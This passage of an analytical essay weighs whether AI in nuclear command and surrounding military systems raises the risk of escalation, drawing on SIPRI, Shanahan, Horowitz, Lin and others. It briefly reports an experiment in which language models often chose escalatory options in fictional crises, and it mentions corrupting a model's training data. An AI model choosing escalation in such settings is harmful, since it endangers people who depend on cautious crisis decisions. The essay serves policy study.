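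According to SIPRI, military AI could lead to nuclear escalation by three routes, one of which is shorter decision times. If AI helps one side detect targets and strike faster, the other has less time to work out what has happened and may adopt faster systems of its own. This makes a misreading more likely, particularly where a state keeps missiles ready to launch within minutes, as Russia and the United States do.

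Decision-support systems, which describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend what to do, could also raise the risk. A commander who sees a recommendation without its reasoning cannot easily tell which facts the program ignored, and may act on advice that misses something essential. Even a program that only describes events can influence the decision through its wording and layout. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, such as where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as whether a government is bluffing. AI handles puzzles much better, but in a nuclear crisis leaders mostly need help with mysteries. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which LLMs often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. This is weak support for the argument because the models were making the decisions, not advising an officer.

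Finally, AI could raise the risk through autonomous conventional weapons that can find and destroy mobile launchers, submarines or command posts. A country that has such weapons may be tempted to attack a rival's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, and the rival may be tempted to fire first. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

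The war in Ukraine provides some evidence. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 widened its stated conditions for nuclear use, much as the argument predicts, by listing drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. But Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the strikes, and it is unclear how much AI contributed to them.

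SIPRI asks whether AI creates new risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of escalation, but does not give a definite answer. Its wording mostly suggests that AI worsens old risks. For example, it writes that AI may "amplify" the risks of entanglement and that automation bias is not a new problem for armed forces. It comes closest to identifying something new when it says that AI may alter where, how and by whom critical military decisions are made. If AI mainly worsens old risks, old remedies such as hotlines and advance notification should still help.

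### Errors that compound

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first operational AI program, worries in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that small errors could spread. He notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a vast number of conventional networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise.

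Suppose an image classifier mislabels a truck as a missile launcher. Another program uses the label to estimate the enemy's readiness, and an LLM puts the estimate into an intelligence summary. A president reading the summary may mistake this one error for agreement among three sources.

Suppose two warning systems each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days. If both depend on the same faulty model, this will happen about once in 1,000 days, and the second alarm will add no evidence that an attack is under way.

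Shanahan describes four possible sources of such errors: AI inside nuclear command, AI in neighbouring conventional and intelligence systems, LLMs in ordinary offices, and AI agents, which are programs that act on their own across networks. He considers LLMs a more immediate danger than people assume, because staff may use them for work unrelated to nuclear weapons and the results may still end up in nuclear planning.

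He then appeals to the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to take an action that might cause catastrophic harm of unknown probability. He argues that no model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, and that war games are useful but insufficient, so nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the chance of disaster.

The difficulty with the principle is that the existing system also carries an unknown risk of disaster, which AI might reduce. Shanahan partly avoids this by distinguishing between uses of AI. He sees clear value and little risk in using it for warhead design and weapon safety. For anything that could influence nuclear decisions, he wants thorough studies, and prohibitions where the combined effects look too dangerous. He thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh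 the benefits.

### Johnson's thesis

In *AI and the bomb* (2023), James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen makes the broadest version of the case, arguing that AI undermines the assumptions on which nuclear deterrence rests. Deterrence works if leaders can understand each other's threats and weigh the consequences. Johnson thinks that faster warfare, too much information and deliberate manipulation make this much harder. A review in Arms Control Today, *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), quotes his conclusion that deterrence logic based on rationality looks like "an increasingly untenable proposition".

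Johnson treats inadvertent escalation as the main danger. Strategists since Herman Kahn, a Cold War theorist, have pictured escalation as a ladder that governments climb one rung at a time. Johnson argues that AI adds rungs and shortcuts, so two governments may disagree about which rung they are on. The book opens with a fictional "flash war" between the United States and China that kills millions in less than two hours. Afterwards, nobody on either side can explain it. The story illustrates the danger but isn't evidence of how likely it is.

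Johnson also revives the idea of catalytic war, which a third party provokes. SIPRI's workshops had considered a similar case, in which someone fabricates a video suggesting that chemical weapons have killed American soldiers, or that American nuclear forces have gone on high alert. Boulanin and colleagues thought intelligence agencies would eventually expose such a fake, but tension could rise sharply in the meantime. They also thought a convincing fake would require scarce expertise, which is much less true now than in 2020.

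According to Arms Control Today, Johnson expects AI to strengthen nuclear command systems but also to give adversaries more ways to attack them.

### An illustrative crisis

In the following hypothetical crisis, every program works as its designers intended. Countries A and B are fighting a limited conventional war at sea. B's mobile launchers can carry conventional or nuclear missiles, and one of its coastal radars serves both air defence and nuclear warning.

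| Time | Program | Correct output | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A's drone tracker | Locates 30 of B's 40 launchers | A's navy keeps drones overhead to protect its ships |
| 09:20 | B's force-protection software | Detects the drones and recommends dispersal | B's commander sends the launchers into the countryside |
| 09:35 | A's warning software | Reports that B has dispersed on this scale only in nuclear exercises | A's staff warn the president that B may be preparing nuclear use |
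| 09:45 | A's planning software | Ranks a conventional strike on the radar as the best way to protect the fleet, if it comes within 20 minutes | A's president approves the strike |
| 10:05 | B's warning software | Reports that the radar is gone and that A can track most of the launchers | B's leader fears that a nuclear attack is coming |

B is now in the same position as the exposed rival in the earlier table, with L1 at 60, L2 at 150 and a threshold of 0.4. B's leader put the chance of a nuclear attack at 5 percent at breakfast, but by 10:05 the estimate is 50 percent. Waiting now has an expected loss of 75, compared with 60 for striking first, so striking first looks better even though A never considered a nuclear attack.

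Testing each program separately would have revealed no fault. A's warning software had no information that A's own drones had caused the dispersal, and A's planning software had none about the radar's second function. People approved every step. A phone call between the two leaders, or an officer who knew what the radar was for, might have stopped the sequence. The same chain of events could occur without AI, but probably more slowly and with fewer launchers exposed.

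A participant in SIPRI's workshops suggested a similar escalation near the Russian naval base at Murmansk. Russian sensors detect an unknown underwater object, Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, and American forces do the same. The object turns out to be an American ally's underwater drone. The ally had lost control of it and failed to tell Washington. Boulanin and colleagues call this a remote possibility.

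In December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone, kept it for about a week and returned it without serious damage to relations. Seizing a submarine with its crew would have been far more dangerous. In this respect, uncrewed systems may make a confrontation easier to contain.

### Kimball's warning

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (September 2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, restated the case in light of rapid advances in AI and the expiry of New START. He warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus of options that omit more creative solutions, and he expects AI agents and self-improving systems to increase the danger. He considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on what the phrase means or how to enforce it.

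He also warns that autonomous weapons with AI targeting could attack nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India launched "such an attack" in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but does not say what India hit or what part AI played. If he is right, the danger is real, but the incident also shows that a nuclear-armed state can suffer such an attack without responding with nuclear weapons.

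Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command as well as conventional forces. A year earlier, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems, and Scharre and Depp thought in June 2026 that such work was a low priority at the Pentagon. The public evidence for Kimball's claim is much stronger for conventional forces than for nuclear command.

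### Does the case assume careless states?

The best reply is that nuclear-armed states know about these dangers and take precautions. A Russian expert at one of SIPRI's workshops said that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time", referring to false alarms like the one that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disbelieved in 1983. States with weapons on alert have therefore learned not to authorise a launch based on a warning from only one system or one type of system. If they used machine learning, they would probably combine several systems with different algorithms and training data.

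Other participants answered that some states, such as North Korea, may lack the money or the will to be so careful. But Boulanin and colleagues note that North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had neither early-warning systems nor operationally deployed nuclear weapons, so a false alarm of this sort seemed unlikely there outside a deep crisis.

Proponents can give a better answer by citing Shanahan's point that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are reading. A government can be strict about AI in nuclear command and still receive an assessment that began with an LLM in an ordinary office. It may then cross-check reports without knowing that they share a source. Testing is another difficulty. In the illustrative crisis, A and B could each test their own systems thoroughly, but they will not test them together because they are enemies.

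Shanahan wants American security leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. If governments enforced such a rule, the argument about AI's hidden influence on nuclear decisions would be much weaker, but the problem of interaction between rivals would remain.

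## The case that AI changes the risk very little

Some analysts agree that AI could in principle cause all the problems described above but doubt that it will make much difference in practice. Some of them trust nuclear-armed states to reject the dangerous uses. Others, whom Geist and Lohn nicknamed "Complacents", expect AI to remain too unreliable and too hard to install to matter for a long time. Still others think wars start over political aims, and that technology mostly affects how governments pursue them.

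### Cautious militaries

Horowitz sets out the argument from military caution, although he presents it as only one side of the debate. He points out that many predictions of disaster assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Militaries don't want a warning system that reports imaginary attacks, and modern militaries test equipment strictly to keep bad systems out of service. In the United States, doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI in critical systems are already a main obstacle to adopting it. Political leaders also have a reason to be cautious, because they want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates, and a machine with the power to launch would take that choice away.

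Some Russian and Chinese experts share the Americans' doubts. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 SIPRI background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh, cites researchers at the Russian defence ministry who see the opacity of current AI and the difficulty of controlling it as a major constraint on using it in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles. Chinese defence experts describe their military's inability to build trustworthy AI as an obstacle.

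The American B-21 bomber can carry nuclear weapons. In 2016 Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said that it would have a crew, and that he particularly wanted a person in the loop because of its nuclear mission. But Chernavskikh describes the B-21 as designed to fly with or without a crew. If so, only policy keeps people aboard on nuclear missions, and a later government could change that policy.

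A military can want a system to work without knowing whether it does. The US Army presumably wanted its Patriot batteries to work in 2003, but they hit friendly forces. Nuclear warning systems are especially hard to test because serious failures are so rare. Suppose a government wants to be 95 percent sure that a new program raises a serious false alarm less than once a century on average. If false alarms occur at random and at a steady rate, the program would have to run for about 300 years without one. (At one false alarm per century, the chance of 300 clean years is e⁻³, or about 5 percent.) Engineers can run many copies on simulated data and cover 300 years in a week, but the result then depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real crisis.

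Caution can also keep out good technology. Horowitz writes that leading Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles, which were already mature, and that the delay in adopting them probably hurt the Union army. Officers who distrust AI in the same way would delay software that prevents accidents as well as software that causes them.

Governments do not always defer to their officers' caution. Horowitz foresees friction between militaries reluctant to adopt unproven technology and governments that want it quickly because they expect wars to be fought at machine speed. The American strategy of January 2026, which calls for an "AI-first" force, looks like this kind of government pressure.

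Russia fits this argument least well, and Horowitz himself calls it a large caveat. Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers, and President Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that testing of Poseidon, the nuclear torpedo formerly called Status-6, was nearly finished. North Korea's Kim Jong Un has urged his engineers to put AI into the nuclear torpedoes they are developing. These choices may be calculated, since a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate could prefer a weapon it controls poorly to one that an enemy can destroy.

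The desire for control can also favour automation. Horowitz notes that an autocrat who distrusts his officers might prefer to have fewer people between himself and a launch, because fewer people could then refuse an order. An American president who wants control might instead keep people in the system.

### Slow adoption

Chernavskikh's paper gives the most detailed account of what could slow the adoption of AI in nuclear forces even if governments wanted it. Some of the obstacles are technical. Models produce falsehoods that sound confident, and the chief technology officer of the CIA suggested treating generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend". It is hard to trace how a large model reached a result, and techniques that make models easier to explain have so far reduced their performance somewhat. An enemy can corrupt a model's training data or inputs, and engineers who harden a model against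 such attacks often make it worse at spotting new threats.

Nuclear forces pose particular difficulties for AI. Their existing rule-based programs are predictable, and connecting an LLM to old military equipment would probably require extensive modifications. There have been few nuclear crises to learn from, and even fewer resemble today's rivalries among several nuclear powers. Much of the relevant data is secret, and only a few officials can see it. Governments also keep their red lines vague on purpose, so a program that advises on escalation has little information about where those lines are.

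Access to chips is a further constraint. According to figures Chernavskikh cites, the United States and its allies accounted for 92 percent of the value of the global semiconductor supply chain. After Western sanctions cut Russia's access to good hardware in 2022, the Russian government scaled back its national AI plan and turned first to building up its own microelectronics industry. Chernavskikh concludes that advanced AI may not be worth the cost for some nuclear-armed states.

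Two years later, this forecast has held up well for American nuclear command, judging by Scharre and Depp's assessment, but less well for the forces around it. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said that most commercial systems built on LLMs were not yet mature enough to comply with the Pentagon's principles. But by 2026 the Pentagon was planning to put such systems on its classified networks.

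Some of these obstacles will probably last longer than others. Progress in AI is most likely to reduce unreliability, and models have improved a good deal since 2024. Old equipment is a temporary barrier in the United States, which is modernising its nuclear command system. The shortage of real nuclear crises to learn from will last as long as such crises remain rare.

The shortage of chips is a limited constraint because it mainly affects states that want to build their own large models. According to SIPRI, most of the AI that militaries already use needs much less computing power. The US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, took one year to develop a system for detecting underwater threats by adding commercial machine learning to existing underwater drones.

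Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues more generally that AI's success in business may be a poor guide to its performance in combat. Commercial AI works well where companies have plentiful data, many chances to train and a stable legal order, whereas war is rare, unpredictable and lawless. New technology also needs supporting changes, such as the roads, repair shops and petrol stations that cars required.

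Lindsay's main precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan for an automated system to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its supporters argued that only computers could react fast enough, but it remained a research programme. Lindsay suggests that people will keep predicting war at machine speed within ten years and that it will never arrive.

Lindsay's theory predicts slow adoption more clearly for combat than for offices, where data are plentiful and staff repeat the same tasks. He seems to agree, since Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (2026) quotes him as saying that "decision support systems are where the real action is", by which he means intelligence analysis, administration and military planning. Shanahan worries about AI influencing nuclear decisions through such systems.

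Technology that disappoints can still frighten people. In a review of a book by the political scientist Joshua Rovner, India's World writes that new technologies have repeatedly raised hopes of a decisive advantage, then fears of being outpaced.

Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest if AI develops at a moderate pace, when enthusiasm is strong enough to get a system deployed but researchers have not solved its safety problems. He expects few accidents if AI develops very slowly, because militaries will judge it unready, and fewer if it develops very fast, because engineers may fix its faults sooner.

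### Politics before technology

In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that technology rarely changes what a state wants. He expects the United States and its allies to use AI to defend the existing international order, which benefits them, and Russia and China to use AI to revise it. He cites a dataset in which Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents.

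He also rejects the idea that a state will fire its weapons because it fears losing them. Such a state has many other options, and starting a nuclear war is the riskiest and most destructive of them. This is a fair criticism of any model with only two choices, including Ellsberg's. But some of the other options are dangerous too. In the illustrative crisis above, B dispersed its launchers, and A mistook this for preparation for nuclear use.

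Kroenig then questions whether an even balance keeps the peace. In the bargaining theory of war, which many political scientists accept, evenly matched rivals find it harder to settle a dispute because each can believe it would win. If one side is obviously stronger, the weaker side knows it should give way. An AI that gave one country clear nuclear superiority might therefore make war less likely. Kroenig cites statistical evidence that even balances are associated with conflict, but hardly any of those conflicts can have been between nuclear-armed states, because so few states have had nuclear weapons. Superiority would also have to last to keep the peace, and a weaker rival that expects its position to get worse may see a reason to fight now.

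The end of the Cold War is better evidence for the importance of politics. Fear of nuclear war faded in the 1990s even though Washington and Moscow kept thousands of warheads, and by 2010 the American national security strategy declared that the spectre of nuclear war had lifted. Relations had changed far more than the weapons had. In Ellsberg's terms, politics mostly determines p, a leader's estimate of the probability that the rival is about to strike, while technology mostly determines the threshold. The threshold matters only once a crisis has raised p, so politics can matter more almost all the time even if technology can still matter in the worst crisis.

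Kroenig thinks the threat from new technology is more pervasive than other writers have recognised, because any technology that tips the local military balance in eastern Europe or East Asia could tempt Russia or China to attack an American ally or partner. The United States might then join the war, and either side might use nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Gopalaswamy (2018), in *Will disruptive technology cause nuclear war?*, had already argued that a shift in the balance of power was a more likely and more dangerous cause of nuclear war than the mechanisms other analysts emphasised. Kroenig's work therefore gives little support to the claim that AI changes the risk very little, though it does support the claim that it matters who has AI.

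A further problem is that leaders in Moscow and Beijing would act on their own estimate of p. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States or its allies using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China, but those leaders may imagine it easily, as the Soviet officials who supplied VRYAN with data did.

### Ordinary military AI

Even a state that is careful with its nuclear weapons will probably use AI in its conventional forces. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz calls the use of AI in conventional intelligence and surveillance inevitable. Because nuclear command relies partly on the same sensors, banning AI from dedicated nuclear systems would not keep it entirely out of nuclear command.

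Sceptics argue that nuclear-armed states may be able to handle conventional wars even if AI makes them much faster. Horowitz notes that states already plan for nuclear use in wars that are going badly, with little time to decide, so even a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. Physical limits on tracking missiles and submarines would also help the losing side keep its ability to retaliate. He adds that this reasoning is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

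### A small change in a small probability

Even if the sceptics are right that AI changes the annual risk only slightly, the effect can add up over many years. If the probability of nuclear war is q in every year, and the years are independent, the probability of at least one nuclear war in n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The annual figures below are invented for illustration.

| Annual probability of nuclear war | Probability over 50 years |
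|---|---|
| 0.05 percent throughout | 2.5 percent |
| 0.1 percent throughout | 4.9 percent |
| 0.15 percent throughout | 7.2 percent |
| 0.5 percent for ten years, then 0.1 percent | 8.6 percent |

Even a small rise in the annual risk, from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, adds more than 2 percentage points to the probability of a nuclear war over 50 years. A short dangerous period can add even more, as the last row shows. If militaries trust AI too much for its first ten years and then learn to use it well, a sceptic could be right that AI changes the risk very little in most of the 50 years and still underestimate the total risk.

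Nobody could detect a rise in the annual probability of nuclear war from 0.1 to 0.15 percent. The chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war is about 92 percent at the lower probability and about 89 percent at the higher one. A long peace fits both figures almost equally well, so it cannot show that AI has made no difference. If AI instead cut the annual probability from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the risk over 50 years would roughly halve, but the change would be just as hard to detect.

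## The view that the effect depends on the task and the state

Many analysts refuse to say whether AI in nuclear forces raises or lowers the risk of war overall, because they think the effect depends on what the AI does and which state uses it. One program might predict when a missile's pump will fail, while another might advise a president on how to answer an attack. The same program may also be far more dangerous in one country than in another.

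War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) says that AI could have "world-ending effects" if nuclear forces use it improperly, but that proper use could reduce the risk by improving warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient. Hardly anyone would disagree, because the claim stated this way leaves open which uses are proper. The more useful writers try to say in advance which uses are safe, and for whom.

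Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy specialist, noticed that experts' opinions about AI in nuclear command tend to follow their older beliefs about nuclear weapons. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), he writes that these debates become less "theological" once people discuss specific applications. Someone who distrusts automation in principle may not object to software that predicts when a component will wear out.

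### Eight uses of AI

In February 2026, more than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy met in Washington and sorted the possible uses of AI into eight groups. According to the March report by the Federation of American Scientists, they did not agree on whether AI makes nuclear forces safer, but they wanted analysts to specify the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk.

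| Use | What the AI would do | Claimed benefit | Possible failure | Time for a person to catch it | Rated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate explosions, ageing and safety | Faster design, better knowledge of old warheads | Wrong simulation, leaked weapon data | Months or years | Low |
| Situation monitoring | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | Earlier and clearer warning | False alarm or missed attack | Minutes for a launch, days for routine intelligence | Disputed |
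| Decision-making | Support leaders' conferences and offer advice | Faster access to information | Wrong or slanted advice | Minutes, or too late | High to extreme |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans and targets | Plans that adapt to events | Wrong target, missing option | Weeks in peacetime, minutes in a crisis | Disputed |
| Communications | Route messages and repair broken links | Orders and recalls get through | Lost, late or false message | Seconds to minutes, if the receiver must confirm | Low |
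| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict breakdowns | Fewer failures | Missed fault, needless repair | Days to months | Low |
| Force management | Help with training, logistics and deployments | Fewer handling errors | Wrong shipment, wrong readiness figure | Hours to weeks | Low |
| Force direction | Anything from crisis messaging to automatic launch | Forces act on orders despite damage | Wrong order, badly reassigned missiles | Possibly none | Low for messaging, extreme for launch |

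The times are rough inferences from how people do each job. The ratings combine views from four sources, all of which rest on judgment: the roundtable, Long's paper for it, an earlier workshop that the same organisation held in February 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*.

The assessors disagree most about warning and planning. Participants in the 2025 workshop counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, and Long thought AI would add only modest risk there. The memo lists early warning, along with decision support, among the uses with "significantly higher stakes". One reason for the difference is that the workshop's participants were thinking of older rule-based programs that merge streams of data. They became more worried when the discussion turned to generative AI, systems such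 as LLMs that produce new text or images. Another reason is that Long compares AI with today's semi-automated warning, which can also raise false alarms, while the memo concentrates on the harm if the AI is wrong.

Long places planning towards the safer end, and his account of it starts with sorting satellite images and plotting bomber routes. The 2025 workshop placed planning among the riskier uses because its participants were thinking of the menus of options from which a president would choose. Both may be right about the part of planning they describe, in which case even eight categories are too few to separate the safer uses from the riskier ones.

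The ratings correspond fairly closely to how long a person has to catch a mistake. Participants in the 2025 workshop were less worried about outputs that people can check without time pressure, particularly where real data and clear measures of success exist. But that time depends on events as well as on the task. With the same program, a planner who has three weeks to check a list of targets in peacetime may have ten minutes in a war.

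A low rating is also a poor guide to how a rival will react. Herbert Lin's Stanford University talk *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers only "operational risk", the risk to a state from its own use of AI, and lists adversaries' uses and arms racing as separate topics. In research and development, for example, a better warhead simulation won't cause an accidental launch. But Long expects AI to help the countries with the most data from past nuclear tests, above all the United States. China has the money and computers but has done few tests, and he thinks it could advance very quickly if it obtained such data or resumed full-scale testing. A use that is safe for its owner could therefore still give rivals a reason to test or build weapons.

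### Function creep

Function creep happens when people introduce a tool for a supporting job and gradually let it shape decisions. A low risk rating is valid only while the tool is used for the job it was assessed for.

Suppose an air force buys software that predicts which missile parts will fail, and technicians use it to order spares. A year later, headquarters turns the predictions into a readiness score for each missile, and planners start to consult the scores when they assign missiles to targets. In a crisis, an officer prepares a briefing slide showing that 95 percent of the missiles are ready today but only 80 percent will be ready in three days. The president now has a reason to act soon, based on a program that nobody tested as a decision aid. An error that once would have led the air force to buy an unnecessary pump could now affect whether the president thinks it is safe to wait.

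Every step in this example is sensible, and none requires changing the code. The Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks", so that a support tool cannot move to a more sensitive function without a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation. A firebreak that applied only to software updates would miss this case. It would also have to apply whenever new people started reading the output or it was used for a new purpose, and someone would have to track those changes, which is tedious in a large organisation.

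Wolfsthal and his colleague Oliver Stephenson warn in the 2025 report that AI may also enter core nuclear command systems without anyone deciding to adopt it, as ordinary computing comes to depend on AI. The layout of a display can also affect how people interpret a warning. Wolfsthal compares a green box announcing that a missile is being fuelled with a flashing red box announcing launch preparations, both of which could be based on the same sensor data.

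A tool may be hard to remove once its use has spread to tasks it shouldn't handle. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that people who rely on automation lose their own skills and may panic when it fails. The officers who knew how to do the job by hand may also have retired by the time reviewers find the problem.

### Lin's method

Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers the most practical way of sorting the uses of AI in nuclear forces. Lin treats machine learning as another way to program a computer, so a state could in principle use AI wherever its nuclear forces already use computers. The possible uses range from an AI that orders a launch to auto-complete in the word processors staff use to write reports. Lin calls the first absurd and says nobody has seriously proposed it, although Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode comes close. His method is meant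 for the uses in between.

Lin gives six marks of a lower-risk use:

- Little is at stake, and the consequences of an error are small.
- Businesses pursue similar uses.
- People have time to review the output.
- Clear criteria exist for judging whether the system works.
- Operators can isolate the system if it fails.
- They have ways of limiting the damage.

Predictive maintenance, one of Lin's own examples, does well on this list. If the software flags a good pump as faulty, the air force replaces it unnecessarily. If it misses a bad one, a missile may fail, but an inspection will probably find the fault first. Airlines and factories have the same problem and a commercial reason to solve it. A technician has days to look at a part before replacing it, and can then take the old one apart to check the prediction. If the program stops working, the crew can go back to replacing parts on a fixed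 schedule.

Lin also points out that machine learning finds correlations and cannot by itself explain causes. This matters little to the technician, who only needs to know that the pump will probably fail, but a great deal to a leader whose software reports an attack. In 1979, an American training tape caused a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI that relied on sensor data alone would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains exactly the data a real attack would produce.

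Using AI for maintenance, which almost everyone rates as low risk, could let a single error affect every missile. Suppose a country has 400 missiles, and each has a 2 percent chance of a fault that inspectors miss. If the faults are independent, about 8 missiles will not work, and the chance that more than 20 fail is less than 1 in 10,000. If one program instead inspects the whole force and has a 2 percent chance of misjudging a part that every missile contains, the average number of failures is still 8, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that all 400 are useless. A rival that found out could attack with much less fear of retaliation from those missiles. Taking apart a few randomly chosen missiles each year would probably expose the problem at low cost, but this safeguard is easy to overlook.

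The six marks work better as a checklist than as a score. A program that advises a president during an attack may resemble many commercial programs, but that doesn't make up for the lack of time to check its advice.

Lin relies on limits that states impose on themselves because he expects treaties on military AI to fail. He argues that even an inspector in the computer room could not tell what a machine does without seeing its code. He also thinks some uses of AI could strengthen human control, since nuclear-armed states give high priority to controlling access to their weapons.

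### Grading and testing

Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, written for the European Leadership Network think tank, argues that the risk depends on the type of model, the function it serves and how far it operates without supervision. An opaque deep-learning model (one built from many layers of artificial neurons) may be tolerable for routing messages, but much less so for advising on nuclear use, where leaders need to understand the reasoning. She considers LLMs exceptionally dangerous in nuclear command because they are both opaque and unreliable. She wants the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain to grade proposed systems and agree on a moratorium on the high-risk ones.

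The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that the United States test each system in three ways. Evaluators would measure how often it confidently presents false information, using data like what it would handle in service. They would watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack it to see how the software and its operators react. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply the framework together with Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces.

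Under Saltini's criteria, predictive maintenance would probably get a low grade as long as a technician approves each repair. The grade would rise if an LLM wrote the readiness reports. The memo's approach would be to run the program on old parts whose fate is known, check whether tired technicians stop inspecting parts the software has passed, and try to corrupt or steal the program's data. The memo notes that even a model of ageing warheads, which it considers a lower-risk use, could leak technical secrets if poorly secured.

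Grading would let rivals agree on categories without showing each other their software. But a reliable LLM and an unreliable one might fall into the same category, and each government would have to describe its systems honestly. Testing provides better evidence about a particular system, but much of that evidence would be secret, so it would do little to reassure a rival. A government could reasonably use grading to rule out some kinds of system, then use testing to decide which of the others to install.

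The European Leadership Network held two tabletop exercises that give some support to testing people as well as software. Saltini reports that leaders seemed more likely to trust the AI's advice when it matched what they already believed, so those inclined towards aggression found aggressive advice easier to accept. An evaluator who measured only average trust would miss this. Exercises with policy experts are weak evidence about real leaders, but the memo's tests could check for the same effect in serving officers.

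Anyone using such a framework should also consider whether AI is needed. The 2025 report recommends comparing each proposal with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology. For example, a government that wants to give its president more time to decide could stop planning to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. This would give the president more time than faster software would, but it has military drawbacks.

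Grading systems one at a time also misses dangers that arise when they interact, as in the hypothetical crisis between countries A and B. Long wants governments to assess AI across all nuclear command functions together, because software that produces options faster could overwhelm the people who must choose among them.

### The same software in different states

Lin argues that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command without looking at the country's forces, command arrangements and doctrine. For example, he says a state without missiles in silos would have less need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be much less dangerous.

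The difference can be very large. Suppose two states install identical warning software that produces one serious false alarm every 20 years. The first relies on silo missiles, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that its leader launches before anyone finds the error. The second keeps its missiles on submarines that would survive an attack, and its leader can wait, so the chance is 1 in 10,000. (The figures are invented.)

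| | Silo missiles, launch on warning | Submarines at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious false alarm in a year | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Chance that the leader launches in response | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Annual risk of accidental war | 0.05 percent | 0.0005 percent |
| Risk over 50 years | 2.5 percent | 0.025 percent |

The software would get the same test result in both countries, but the risk is 100 times greater in the first. The first state would also gain more if AI improved its warning system, because halving the number of false alarms would cut its 50-year risk by more than a percentage point but barely change the second state's.

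Saltini expects doctrine to influence what states want from AI. A state that promises never to use nuclear weapons first, as China does, would mainly want to detect an attack, protect its forces and retaliate accurately. States that may use nuclear weapons first might also value software that speeds up decisions. Britain always keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, so it is particularly interested in secure links to it. Russia cares about keeping its command system working after an attack. These are mostly inferences from published doctrine, and Saltini notes that China's doctrine may be changing.

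### Horowitz's three periods

Horowitz also considers how trust changes over time. His three-period model compares how well a technology works with how well its users think it works. Users overtrust the technology in the first period and undertrust it in the second.

| Period | What users believe | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The system is better than it is | They act on its errors |
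| Trust gap | The system is worse than it is | They ignore or refuse useful help |
| Calibration | Roughly the truth | Lowest of the three |

An officer in the automation bias period might treat a program that is right 80 percent of the time as if it were right 99 percent of the time. Ten years later, the program may actually be right 99 percent of the time, but after several embarrassing failures the officer's successor trusts it no more than a coin toss, and may ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. On this account, those who think AI raises the risk and those who think it lowers the risk could each be right about different periods.

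The model draws on the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", in which inflated hopes give way to disillusionment and then to productive use. Horowitz concedes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never followed this pattern. He has better evidence for the model's separate parts. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. In a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when their capabilities were identical.

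These findings show that people can trust machines too much and too little, but not that one follows the other. Both appeared at the same time in the European Leadership Network's exercises, where many participants fell back on traditional systems while younger ones tended to trust the AI. Horowitz calls the model "notional" and accepts that individuals will differ. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who know a little about AI are especially prone to overconfidence in it, so training might shorten the dangerous period. He also suggests that a slight trust gap could be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias.

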